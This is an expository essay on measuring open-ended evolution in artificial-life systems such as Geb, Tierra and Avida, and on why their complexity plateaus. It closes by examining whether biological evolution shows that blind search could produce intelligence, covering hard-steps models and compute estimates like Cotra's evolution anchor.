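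Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give the formulas. If *a*ᵢ(*t*) is the counter of component *i*, and components that have died out no longer count, then:

- diversity *D* is the number of components present
- total activity is Σ *a*ᵢ
- mean activity is total activity divided by *D*
- new activity is the sum of the counters that lie between two limits, *a*₀ and *a*₁, divided by *D*

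The lower limit should be high enough to exclude most components that survive by luck, and the upper one low enough to exclude established components. Suppose a population has three genotypes, X, Y and Z, and only a counter of exactly 2 falls within the limits:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter of X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter of Y | – | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Counter of Z | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
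| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total activity | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

At step 3, for example, only Y is within the limits, so new activity is 2 ÷ 3. But Y dies out immediately afterwards, and may have lasted two steps by chance.

To estimate the effect of chance, Bedau and colleagues run a neutral "shadow" alongside the real system. Each birth or death in the real run is matched by one in the shadow, but there the parent or the organism that dies is chosen at random. Mutation rates are the same in both. Adaptation therefore can't explain why a genotype persists in the shadow. If the shadow's mean activity at step 5 were 2.5, only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 of the real population's mean activity would count as adaptive.

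The shadow also helps to set the limits for new activity. High counters are more common in the real run, and low ones are more common in the shadow. The limits are just below and just above the value at which a counter is equally likely to come from the real run or the shadow.

### Echo, Evita and the fossils

Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to define three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
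|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all shadows; Echo with very high or very low mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | fossil record |

In class 3, total activity grows without limit because diversity does. Bedau and colleagues never found class 3 in Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate, though they varied the mutation rate, how often agents interacted and the resources they needed to stay alive.

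*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) compared the fossil record with Evita, a system of self-copying programs similar to Tierra. Diversity and total activity rose strongly in the fossil record but not in Evita. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not reach the highest class either.

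The fossil result came from two databases, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. It is less certain than it looks in the table. Bedau and colleagues did not use a shadow, because they assumed that any family that left fossils must have been reasonably well adapted. They also acknowledged that fewer old fossils than recent ones are available to study, which makes diversity appear to rise.

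Standish adds that the breakup of the continents could have raised diversity without evolution becoming any more inventive. If the number of species an area supports is proportional to the area raised to the power 0.3, splitting one continent into six equal, isolated ones multiplies diversity by

6 × (1/6)^0.3 = 6^0.7 ≈ 3.5

He calls this a rough calculation, but it would explain a significant part of the growth since the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago.

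### The system that passed

In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon claimed that Geb was the first artificial system to pass. Geb's agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. Each has a small neural network that grows according to rules in its genome and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. Agents can turn, move, mate and kill. There is no fitness score, so all selection comes from what they do to each other.

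Geb's components were the parts of the growth rules that agents actually used. Their diversity was bounded, partly because there was room for only 400 agents, but mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive. The 1998 table has no row for this combination, so Channon added a row to class 3, since total activity grows without limit if either diversity or mean activity does. A later version of the scheme, which Standish describes, has four classes and requires unbounded diversity for the highest, so Geb would not reach it.

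After passing the test, Channon looked for flaws in it and found two. First, the shadow evolves separately, so after millions of steps it may have little in common with the population it is supposed to mirror. Second, a single component that never dies can make the mean grow forever. Suppose nine components have counters of 5 and a tenth has survived since the start. After 1,000 steps the mean is 104.5, and after 10,000 it is 1,004.5, but the median is 5 both times.

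He therefore used the median as well as the mean, and reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. Before each reset, he compared the two component by component:

| Component present in | Change in its counter |
|---|---|
| real run only | +1 |
| both, or neither | 0 |
| shadow only | −1 |

If X survived all five steps in the toy population but was lost under random selection in two of them, its adjusted counter would be 2 instead of 5. A useless component's counter is as likely to fall as to rise. Channon therefore took the most negative counter in a run, reversed its sign, and counted a component as a new adaptation when its counter first reached that value.

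Geb passed the revised test in 15 of 20 runs. In three of the others, the population effectively died out, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blamed the small populations. In his later paper, he writes that Geb is still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed.

It is hard to say which new abilities evolved in Geb. The first successful species turned in circles while trying to mate and kill, and a later one evolved to face its members and attack them. After that, the networks became too complicated to interpret. The test shows that new components kept proving useful, but not that they produced abilities a person would recognise as new.

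The most recent attempt failed. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) reports 20 runs of a simulated world of predators and prey, each lasting 2 million steps. Unadjusted total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. With Channon's adjustments, no run passed and new activity was almost always zero, so the unadjusted totals were misleading in the eight runs that had seemed to succeed.

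### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

Building a shadow for every system is laborious. In 2019, Emily Dolson and colleagues proposed a set of measures called MODES, which instead ignores any component that has no descendants after a chosen number of generations. It then measures four things about the rest:

- Change is the number of components that were absent at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number that have never appeared at any earlier check.
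- Complexity is that of the most complex component, for example the number of instructions that matter in its genome.
- Ecology is the diversity of the components, taking into account how common each one is.

Measuring change and novelty separately helps identify what a system lacks. If a population alternates forever between hosts A and B, as in the simplest arms race, change stays positive but novelty falls to zero once both have appeared. Channon objects that filtering for persistence doesn't remove lineages that persist by chance. Even without selection, some lineages last a long time.

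Another alternative is non-neutral activity, which credits a component only when its share of the population rises. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) uses this measure for a cellular automaton with continuous values instead of discrete states, because the measure gives no credit for periods when nothing changes. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) gives the formula, which sums the squares of all rises and ignores falls.

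The result depends on how often the experimenter checks. If a component grows from 10% to 30% between two checks, it adds 0.2² = 0.04. With an extra check at 20%, it adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The measure also can't distinguish new components from old ones that become common again. Host A or B would add 0.8² = 0.64 each time it rose from 10% to 90%, however often this had happened before.

### Asking a trained model

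For all these measures, someone must decide what the components are. A trained model can instead compare whole patterns or behaviours. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each pattern into a short list of numbers and can reconstruct the pattern from them. Patterns with very different lists count as different kinds of behaviour, so the lists provide a measure of the population's variety.

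Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models to judge novelty and learnability, because they have learned something from human data about what people find interesting. Such a judge could recognise that two programs do the same thing in different ways, which a count of genotypes would miss. But it may overlook novelty that people have never described.

The Lenia paper, citing Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, warns that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined in advance. Hughes and colleagues, however, think measuring open-endedness is both possible and important. Their observer keeps learning as the system runs, which partly answers the objection. A model with fixed weights can't adapt in this way, so it may represent a new kind of organism with numbers similar to those of a familiar one.

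### How far can the tests be trusted?

The choice of component can change whether evolution is judged open-ended. Suppose a program keeps the same copying loop for 1,000 steps while a mutation changes one of its idle instructions every 10 steps. The loop's counter reaches 1,000 if the components are pieces of code, but no counter gets above 10 if they are whole genotypes. Channon avoided whole genotypes partly for this reason, and de Pinho and Sinapayen think their simulation might do better if they counted individuals or species instead of genes. Bedau and colleagues admit that their statistics can't directly detect a new kind of component. For example, in a record of single cells, the first animals would show up only indirectly, as new types of cell.

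Bedau and colleagues call a statistic unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero as time goes to infinity. A finite run cannot establish this, because a curve that rises for 8 million steps may flatten in the ninth million. The definition also excludes slow growth. A statistic that grows as the square root of time never stops growing, but its ratio falls from 0.01 after 10,000 steps to 0.0001 after 100 million and keeps approaching zero, so it counts as bounded.

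Memory is finite too, so no computer can hold unbounded diversity. Channon's procedure therefore also tests whether diversity and complexity keep rising as the experimenter enlarges the system. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month. Limiting the claim to a time horizon weakens it but lets an experiment test it.

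It may also be possible to pass Channon's revised test without evolving much that is new. For example, programs might always need the same six components to reproduce, and earn extra offspring by matching a random password that changes every 10,000 steps. Each new password that evolves is a new adaptation, so new activity stays positive. If the population never contains more than four passwords, most components belong to the permanent six, and the median rises for as long as random selection would often have lost those six. In theory, these programs would pass, although they evolve nothing new except the latest password.

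Fooling the revised test may be harder in practice. Channon reports that Adam Stout and Lee Spector tried to do so with systems that nobody would call lifelike. They used random drift, fixed goals, and goals that changed at regular intervals, and none passed. They found that with simple goals, populations that kept innovating tended to lose their earlier adaptations, while those that kept their adaptations stopped innovating.

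## Why do artificial ecologies stop producing complexity?

Geb's success is unusual. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Ray writes in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra inevitably ends in "permanent evolutionary stasis" after a long period of adaptation, though he doesn't say how long. Such a claim means little unless we know which quantity stopped growing and how long the run continued.

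### How complex were Tierra's programs?

The best evidence for Tierra comes from Standish, who measured a program's complexity by estimating how many other programs behave in the same way. For a program of ℓ instructions,

complexity = ℓ − log₃₂ *N*

Here *N* is the number of programs of that length with the same behaviour, and 32 is the number of instructions in Tierra's language. If 32²⁰ programs of 80 instructions behave the same way, each has a complexity of 60, because 20 freely varying positions would also give 32²⁰ programs.

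Behaviour in Tierra includes what programs do to each other, so Standish ran programs in pairs. He recorded whether each one reproduced, what its offspring was, how long it took, and how often it used labels in the other program. There were too many programs (32²⁰) to check individually, so he followed chains of up to two harmless mutations and sampled at random where many changes made no difference. The calculation took nearly eight years of processor time. Counting the positions that tolerated no change took about three hours and gave similar results.

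For the run of 6 billion instructions that produced 26 types of program, he obtained these values, among others:

| First appeared (millions of instructions) | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 45 | 36.8 |
| 359 | 236 | 63.8 |
| 402 | 182 | 49.2 |
| 2,434 | 198 | 39.4 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34.3 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26.2 |

New types kept appearing, except between 402 million and about 2.4 billion executed instructions, but none exceeded the complexity of the 80-instruction program. The 397-instruction program contained about half as much information as the 80-instruction one.

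This was a single run, which Standish says was not especially long. He also measured programs one at a time. A program that relies on its neighbours needs less information of its own, so the whole community may have become more complex while its members became simpler. Ray thinks there is a case for this, at least before stasis set in.

### Network Tierra

Ray wanted individual programs to become more complex too. He observed that much of the growth in complexity on earth happened in a few major transitions, such as from single cells to multicellular bodies. Network Tierra was his attempt to reproduce this. Its organisms were programs with several threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Ray treated each thread as a cell, and two threads as the same type of cell if they executed the same code. He measured success by the number of cell types, which started at two.

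The ancestor had two reproductive cells, which each copied half of the genome, and eight sensory cells, which compared conditions on different computers and recommended where to send the offspring. Blakeslee reports in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the network had 150 computers around the world. Tierra stopped running on a computer whenever someone used it, so the available processor time kept changing. To prevent small programs that never moved from taking over, Ray added what he called *The Apocalypse* (1997), which periodically killed every organism on a computer.

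In the first tests, the organisms lost their sensory cells. *Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes a typical descendant with 256 identical reproductive cells. This descendant used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its genome and moved between computers at random.

Joseph Hart, a programmer who worked with Ray, then found bugs in the sensory system. After he and Ray fixed them, the sensory cells persisted. Ray (1998) reports in *Functional Sensory System* that some genes were duplicated and the two copies gradually diverged, with one active in the reproductive cells and the other in the sensory cells. Organisms also evolved various ways of choosing a computer, as Ray and Hart describe in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (1999). Eventually the sensory cells split into two types, bringing the total number of cell types to three.

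When the bug made the sensory cells supply bad information, the organisms fell back to one cell type, but with good information they kept two types and later gained a third. Ray reported no further increase, and Standish wrote a few years later that the project had not produced the growth in complexity it was meant to. Ray's accounts don't include the length of the successful runs, so three cell types may have been a plateau or just where the observations ended.

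### Does the environment run out of rewards?

Standish reports a common view that Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. If so, adding problems worth solving should restart the growth of complexity, and growth should stop again once the organisms have solved them. Avida's results fit both predictions. Genomes grew longest where Ofria and colleagues rewarded the most logical operations, and the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced had only its copying left to improve once it had mastered all nine functions.

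In Avida, the experimenters supplied the problems. For evolution to continue without experimenters, organisms would have to create new problems and opportunities for each other. One way is niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings, as bacteria do when their waste becomes food for other bacteria.

Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, ran experiments totaling more than a million generations in a system without a fitness score. Evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs, but with so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Niche construction alone did not break the plateau in complexity compared with a sham control, so letting organisms change their environment does not necessarily reward greater complexity. There was preliminary evidence that structures began to diversify when the system also protected new species.

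Language-model agents might build a richer environment for themselves. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world in which such agents shape their own activities without preset goals. Even if their culture kept growing, it would be hard to distinguish what evolved there from what the models had already learned from people.

### Four proposed conditions

In 2014, Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four conditions that they considered necessary for open-ended evolution:

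- Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
- New kinds of individual must create new ways to meet that criterion.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- There must be no limit in principle to the size and complexity of phenotypes.

Any organism that meets a minimal criterion may reproduce. Unlike a higher score, exceeding the criterion brings no further advantage. *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (Gregor and Besse, 2021) gives the example of collecting enough energy.

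Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test their four conditions. Its coloured creatures can reproduce only if they settle somewhere that matches their own colours. A settled creature becomes part of the landscape, so a new colour pattern creates a place where others might settle. Experimenters can switch off a condition, for example by preventing settled creatures from changing the landscape, and compare the results. Such a test can show that a condition matters in Chromaria, but not that every open-ended system needs it or that the four together are enough.

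Jonathan Brant and Stanley later evolved mazes together with programs that solve them. Each had to meet only a minimal criterion to reproduce: a maze had to be solved by some program, and a program had to solve some maze. Many different mazes and solvers coexisted, but such a criterion can preserve variety without pushing evolution towards anything harder. Gregor and Besse compare the process to a random walk through solvable mazes and would like stronger selection.

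### Do fixed rules hold evolution back?

The designers of Tierra and Avida decided what counts as an organism and how the virtual machine reads its genome. Taylor, who had experimented with his own Tierra-like model, Cosmos, criticised such models in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999) for predefining the structure of organisms, restricting their ecological interactions, and lacking competition for matter or energy.

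If fixed rules cause the plateau, a system whose rules of interpretation can evolve should keep producing complexity for longer than an otherwise identical system with fixed rules. Comparing the two would test Ashford and colleagues' suggestion that the interpreter may have to evolve. Coreworld is a partial test, because it had no predefined organisms and still reached a plateau. Its brittle language may have been the cause, so the result shows only that removing the boundaries between organisms is not enough to prevent a plateau.

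Gregor and Besse propose a world made of small neural networks, with no built-in individuals or reproduction, but they implemented only a simplified version. Sharma suggests evolving a system's physical laws as a next step. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) applies population-based training to worlds of neural cellular automata, copying and altering the settings of the more successful runs. This moves some of the search from the organisms to the worlds they live in, but someone still has to define what counts as a successful world.

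### Were the runs too small or too short?

In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray was certain that digital evolution had not yet had enough time and space, but thought the digital medium might also be poorer than chemistry. Lenski's long-running experiment with bacteria helps show what more time can reveal.

Since 1988, Lenski and his colleagues have kept twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks with a small, constant supply of glucose. Every day they transfer 1% of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that fitness, measured in competition with the ancestor, was still rising after 50,000 generations. It followed a power law,

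fitness = (1 + *bt*)^*a*

where *t* is the number of generations. This curve rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. The next table compares it with a curve that can never exceed 1.75, using illustrative values (*a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.005 for the power law):

| Generation | Power law | Curve with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| 50,000 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
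| 500,000 | 2.19 | 1.74 |

At 10,000 generations the curves are almost equal, and an observer could easily mistake slow growth for a plateau. New abilities can also evolve late. One of the twelve populations took more than 30,000 generations to evolve the ability to grow on citrate, although citrate had been in the liquid all along.

The digital runs had fewer generations than this, but the larger difference is in the number of individuals:

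| | Bacteria, one population | Avida, EQU experiments | Tierra, Standish's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals at one time | about 5 million to 500 million | 3,600 | probably a few hundred or fewer |
| Generations | 50,000 | almost 16,000 | roughly 10,000–20,000 |
| Births | nearly 4 trillion | about 58 million | a few million |

The Tierra figures are estimates that assume the usual memory of 60,000 instructions, 80% full, and 6 to 10 steps to copy each instruction. Comparing births exaggerates the bacteria's advantage, because bacteria copy themselves much more accurately than digital organisms do. If roughly one bacterial birth in every 1,000 to 2,000 introduces a mutation, each bacterial population produced a few billion mutations, compared with about 13 million in an Avida population.

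Short runs may be misleading, since program length in Tierra sometimes barely changed for over a billion steps before it jumped. Standish likewise suggests that complexity may take much longer to accumulate in unused parts of the genome. Memory did not directly limit program length in his run, since the longest program had only 526 instructions. But the occupied part of the usual memory would have held only about 90 programs of that length, and selection is weaker in a population that small.

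The bacteria kept adapting to a constant environment for tens of thousands of generations. This doesn't establish that complexity keeps growing, because a bacterium can become fitter by using glucose more efficiently or by losing a function it no longer needs. In some genetic programming runs, the score similarly kept improving slightly on one fixed problem. More time may therefore bring further adaptation without adding much complexity. Ray did not expect a larger version of the original Tierra to escape stasis, so his network also made the environment more varied.

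### Higher levels and early winners

Even a large population may stop gaining complexity if its organisms cannot combine into new kinds of individual, the way cells combined into bodies. If this explains the plateau, systems in which organisms can join into larger units should keep gaining complexity after others have stopped. Network Tierra did not test how such units arise, because its ancestor already had two types of cell. In other experiments, digital cells that could form groups evolved division of labour and programmed cell death, but the designers had given groups extra resources.

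*Hash Chemistry* (2026) builds on Sayama's earlier search for a simpler route. In his original model, a mathematical function assigns a fitness value to any group of elements, however large, so there are vastly more possibilities at larger group sizes. The number of different groups that had reproduced kept rising throughout his runs, and the groups tended to get larger. This supports the idea that new levels provide room for novelty. But the function's values are arbitrary, so a larger group doesn't have to do anything more complicated to score well.

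Evolution can also stop because one successful type takes over before others have had time to develop. If so, protecting variety should delay the plateau. Barricelli's runs lasted much longer once he imposed variety, and parasites in Avida led to more complex hosts. Sharma's preliminary result with protected species is consistent with this. Gregor and Besse note that methods that deliberately preserve different kinds of solution can find a better final solution than direct optimisation, though a person usually has to choose which differences matter.

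The best-supported explanation is that complexity stops growing when the environment no longer rewards it. Organisms have responded when experimenters changed the rewards, and repairing the sensors in Network Tierra had a similar effect. Experiments also support early convergence as a cause, although protecting variety has so far only postponed the plateau. Short runs and small populations have probably made some plateaus look more permanent than they were. The ideas that much larger runs would produce more complex organisms and that the interpreter must evolve are still conjectures. New levels of organisation have appeared in digital systems, but nobody has shown that they lead to a series of further levels without new help from the designers.

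## Does biological evolution prove that blind search can reach intelligence?

Life on earth did pass through a series of new levels of organisation without a designer, and one of its lineages became intelligent. Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that computers could get there too. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Blind variation and natural selection produced human intelligence.
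2. A computer can run blind variation and selection.
3. Therefore, given enough computation, a computer could produce human-level intelligence again.

If "enough" can mean any amount, the conclusion is hard to deny. But people who make the argument usually want to show that machine intelligence is within reach, which requires much more.

### From Moravec to Bostrom

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give engineers the same confidence. He estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and that electronics could close the gap in a decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objected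 that even with a billion times more power, the ideas of the time might not be enough.

Moravec also explained how evolution avoids trying every combination of parts. Suppose a design has 20 parts, with ten options for each. Trying every combination takes 10²⁰ trials. If the design consists of four units of five parts, and each unit can be tested separately, 4 × 10⁵ trials are enough. This works only if the units are useful before the whole is complete, as the simpler logic functions were in Avida.

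The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. This argument doesn't imply that they would do it by evolving programs.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments. Both assume that intelligence is not very hard for evolution to produce, because evolution produced it. The conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty is that engineers should not find it extremely hard either, whatever method they use. The argument from evolutionary algorithms adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to match the selection that took place on earth. Only this second argument implies that blind search would succeed.

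It is well established that evolution produced the human brain, but what people can do with it is partly due to culture. Moravec thought that humans were probably not the most intelligent animals individually, but were the ones culture had affected most. Cultural change is not entirely blind, because people can predict some of the results of what they try.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

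The argument's weak point is its assumption that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If the universe is large enough, it still evolves somewhere, and everyone who wonders how likely that was lives on a planet where it happened. They all observe that intelligence evolved, just as they would if it evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes produce observers.

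Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You are one of these people, and you discover that your room number is no higher than ten. There are two main approaches:

- The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all the people in the rooms.
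- The self-indication assumption adds that your own existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers.

| Assumptions | Chance of heads before you learn your room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | 50% | 99% |
| Self-sampling and self-indication | 1% | 50% |

With self-sampling alone, the existence of humans is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because all intelligent observers come from planets where intelligence evolved. Adding self-indication multiplies the odds of easy evolution over the hard case above by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would outweigh other evidence favouring the hard case at odds of a trillion trillion to one. They acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion almost without looking at the world. Self-indication also implies that the universe certainly contains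 infinitely many observers like us, if you initially gave this any chance.

### Octopuses and crows

With self-sampling alone, the evidence has to come from developments that were not necessary for the observers' own evolution. One source is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools.

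Nothing about our existence required octopuses or crows to become clever, so the step from primitive nervous systems to brains like theirs was probably not extremely hard. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possibilities that remain:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such animals.
- The step from their intelligence to ours is hard.
- The common ancestor's nervous system was, by luck, unusually easy to extend.

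Convergence can't rule out the last possibility, because all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. There is also no second human-level species to count. Its absence is weak evidence that the final step was hard because, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following, by occupying the same niche or driving them extinct.

### Hard steps

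In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had taken about as long to appear as the sun's lifetime allowed, to within a factor of about two. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if its typical timescale matched the lifetime of a star. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than the time available, and that Earth was a rare exception.

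He attributed the delay to a few hard steps. A hard step is a change that has to happen before intelligence can evolve, and that would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps in time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the planets that succeed within their habitable lifetime *t*ₕ, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore

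(*t* / *t*ₕ)ⁿ

Current estimates suggest that earth is about 80% of the way through its habitable lifetime. The following table shows how many successful planets would have finished by this stage:

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets finished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Humans appeared too early for their evolution to have included dozens of hard steps. The same reasoning suggests that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

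But the timing of the steps is weak evidence of how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error and you hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, locks that would take 1, 10 or 100 hours on average all take about the same time, and so would a lock that took a million years on average. A planet could therefore have had only three hard steps, and the chance of each could have been one in ten or one in 10¹⁰⁰.

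### Were there any hard steps at all?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none. They consider five common candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable. They suggest other explanations:

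- The same change may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out.
- The first organisms to make the change may have taken the available niche.
- The change may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible.

For example, biologists long thought that only the ancestors of plants and algae had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part of the cell. But a group of amoebae seems to have done the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

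Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived late because the environment took a long time to become suitable, for example as oxygen accumulated. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved that model.

Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any one of the transitions might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he argues that this doesn't explain why the major transitions are spaced fairly evenly, at intervals similar to the time Earth has left, or why there is no sign of other civilisations.

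Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. On average, the last of *n* hard steps comes after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable lifetime, so 80% suggests four steps. If earth also spent a total of Δ years in periods when the next step could not happen, the expected time becomes

(*n* *t*ₕ + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

With a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans. Oxygen in the atmospheres of many other planets would count against his model if astronomers could rule out non-biological sources.

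If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolutionary argument becomes stronger, because a computer simulation wouldn't have to repeat the wait for oxygen. A programmer could also skip some hard steps, for instance by starting with a working self-replicator, but not the step to humans, which is on all eight published lists that Mills and colleagues compare.

### From worms to 10⁴¹ operations

Even if evolution needed no special luck, repeating it might take too much computation. The best-known estimate is the "evolution anchor" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when people might be able to train transformative AI. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists it as one of six guesses, or anchors, for how much computation the training would require. The evolution anchor assumes that training would take as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

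*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's steps. An operation here is one arithmetic calculation, such as adding two numbers.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Nematodes (small worms) alive at any time | about 10²¹ |
| Operations per nematode per second | about 10⁴ |
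| Operations per second in all nematodes | 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ |
| Total | 10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ |

Nematodes can stand in for the whole animal kingdom because there are so many of them. Cotra judged that animals with very few neurons perform about as much computation in total as those with the largest brains. A well-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10²¹ nematodes would have about 3 × 10²³ neurons. *How many neurons are there?* (2018) estimates that all animals together have between 10²³ and 10²⁴.

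Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012, assuming 10²⁵ neurons and a billion years of evolution. They concluded that repeating evolution within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total. (Their listed figures for computation per neuron give a low end of 10³⁴ operations per second, not 10³¹.) The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

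### What the estimate leaves out

Sempere objects that animals evolved in an environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. If simulating each nematode's surroundings took a million operations per second, for example, the total would rise to 10⁴³ operations, with only 1% going to the nervous systems. Simulating every molecule would be hopeless. Shulman and Bostrom think that a simpler environment, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. They may be right, but digital ecologies have tended to stop producing complexity in simple environments, so nobody knows how simple the environment could be.

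The estimate also covers only one planet. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, a computer would need about a million attempts on average, or 10⁴⁷ operations.

Other considerations reduce the computation needed. Natural selection did not aim at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck in local optima that a person might notice and avoid. A programmer could also test an organism's abilities without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's 10⁴¹ down to 10¹⁶, which is trivial for a modern computer, but a reduction of five would leave it at 10³⁶.

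For comparison, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the training of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, at about 10²³ operations, and says that the computation available for training has grown about 3.6-fold per year. Six years of growth at that rate gives roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if the largest current run is ten times bigger than this extrapolation, it is still nearly fourteen orders of magnitude short of 10⁴¹.

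The evolution anchor is now mainly of historical interest. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, was too late, chiefly because she underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. Those methods are not blind, because gradient training calculates how to adjust each of a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and the models learn largely from what people have written. The models' progress therefore doesn't show whether blind search could reach intelligence, and neither does the progress of evolutionary systems that use them to write mutations.

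### How much faster than guessing?

Researchers can also use mathematical models to study how the number of trials grows as the problem gets harder. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats an organism as a function that answers yes or no to each situation it meets. An ideal function gives the best answer every time, and an organism's score is the share of situations in which it agrees with the ideal minus the share in which it disagrees. Mutation produces a limited number of variants in each generation, and selection depends only on their scores in a limited number of situations.

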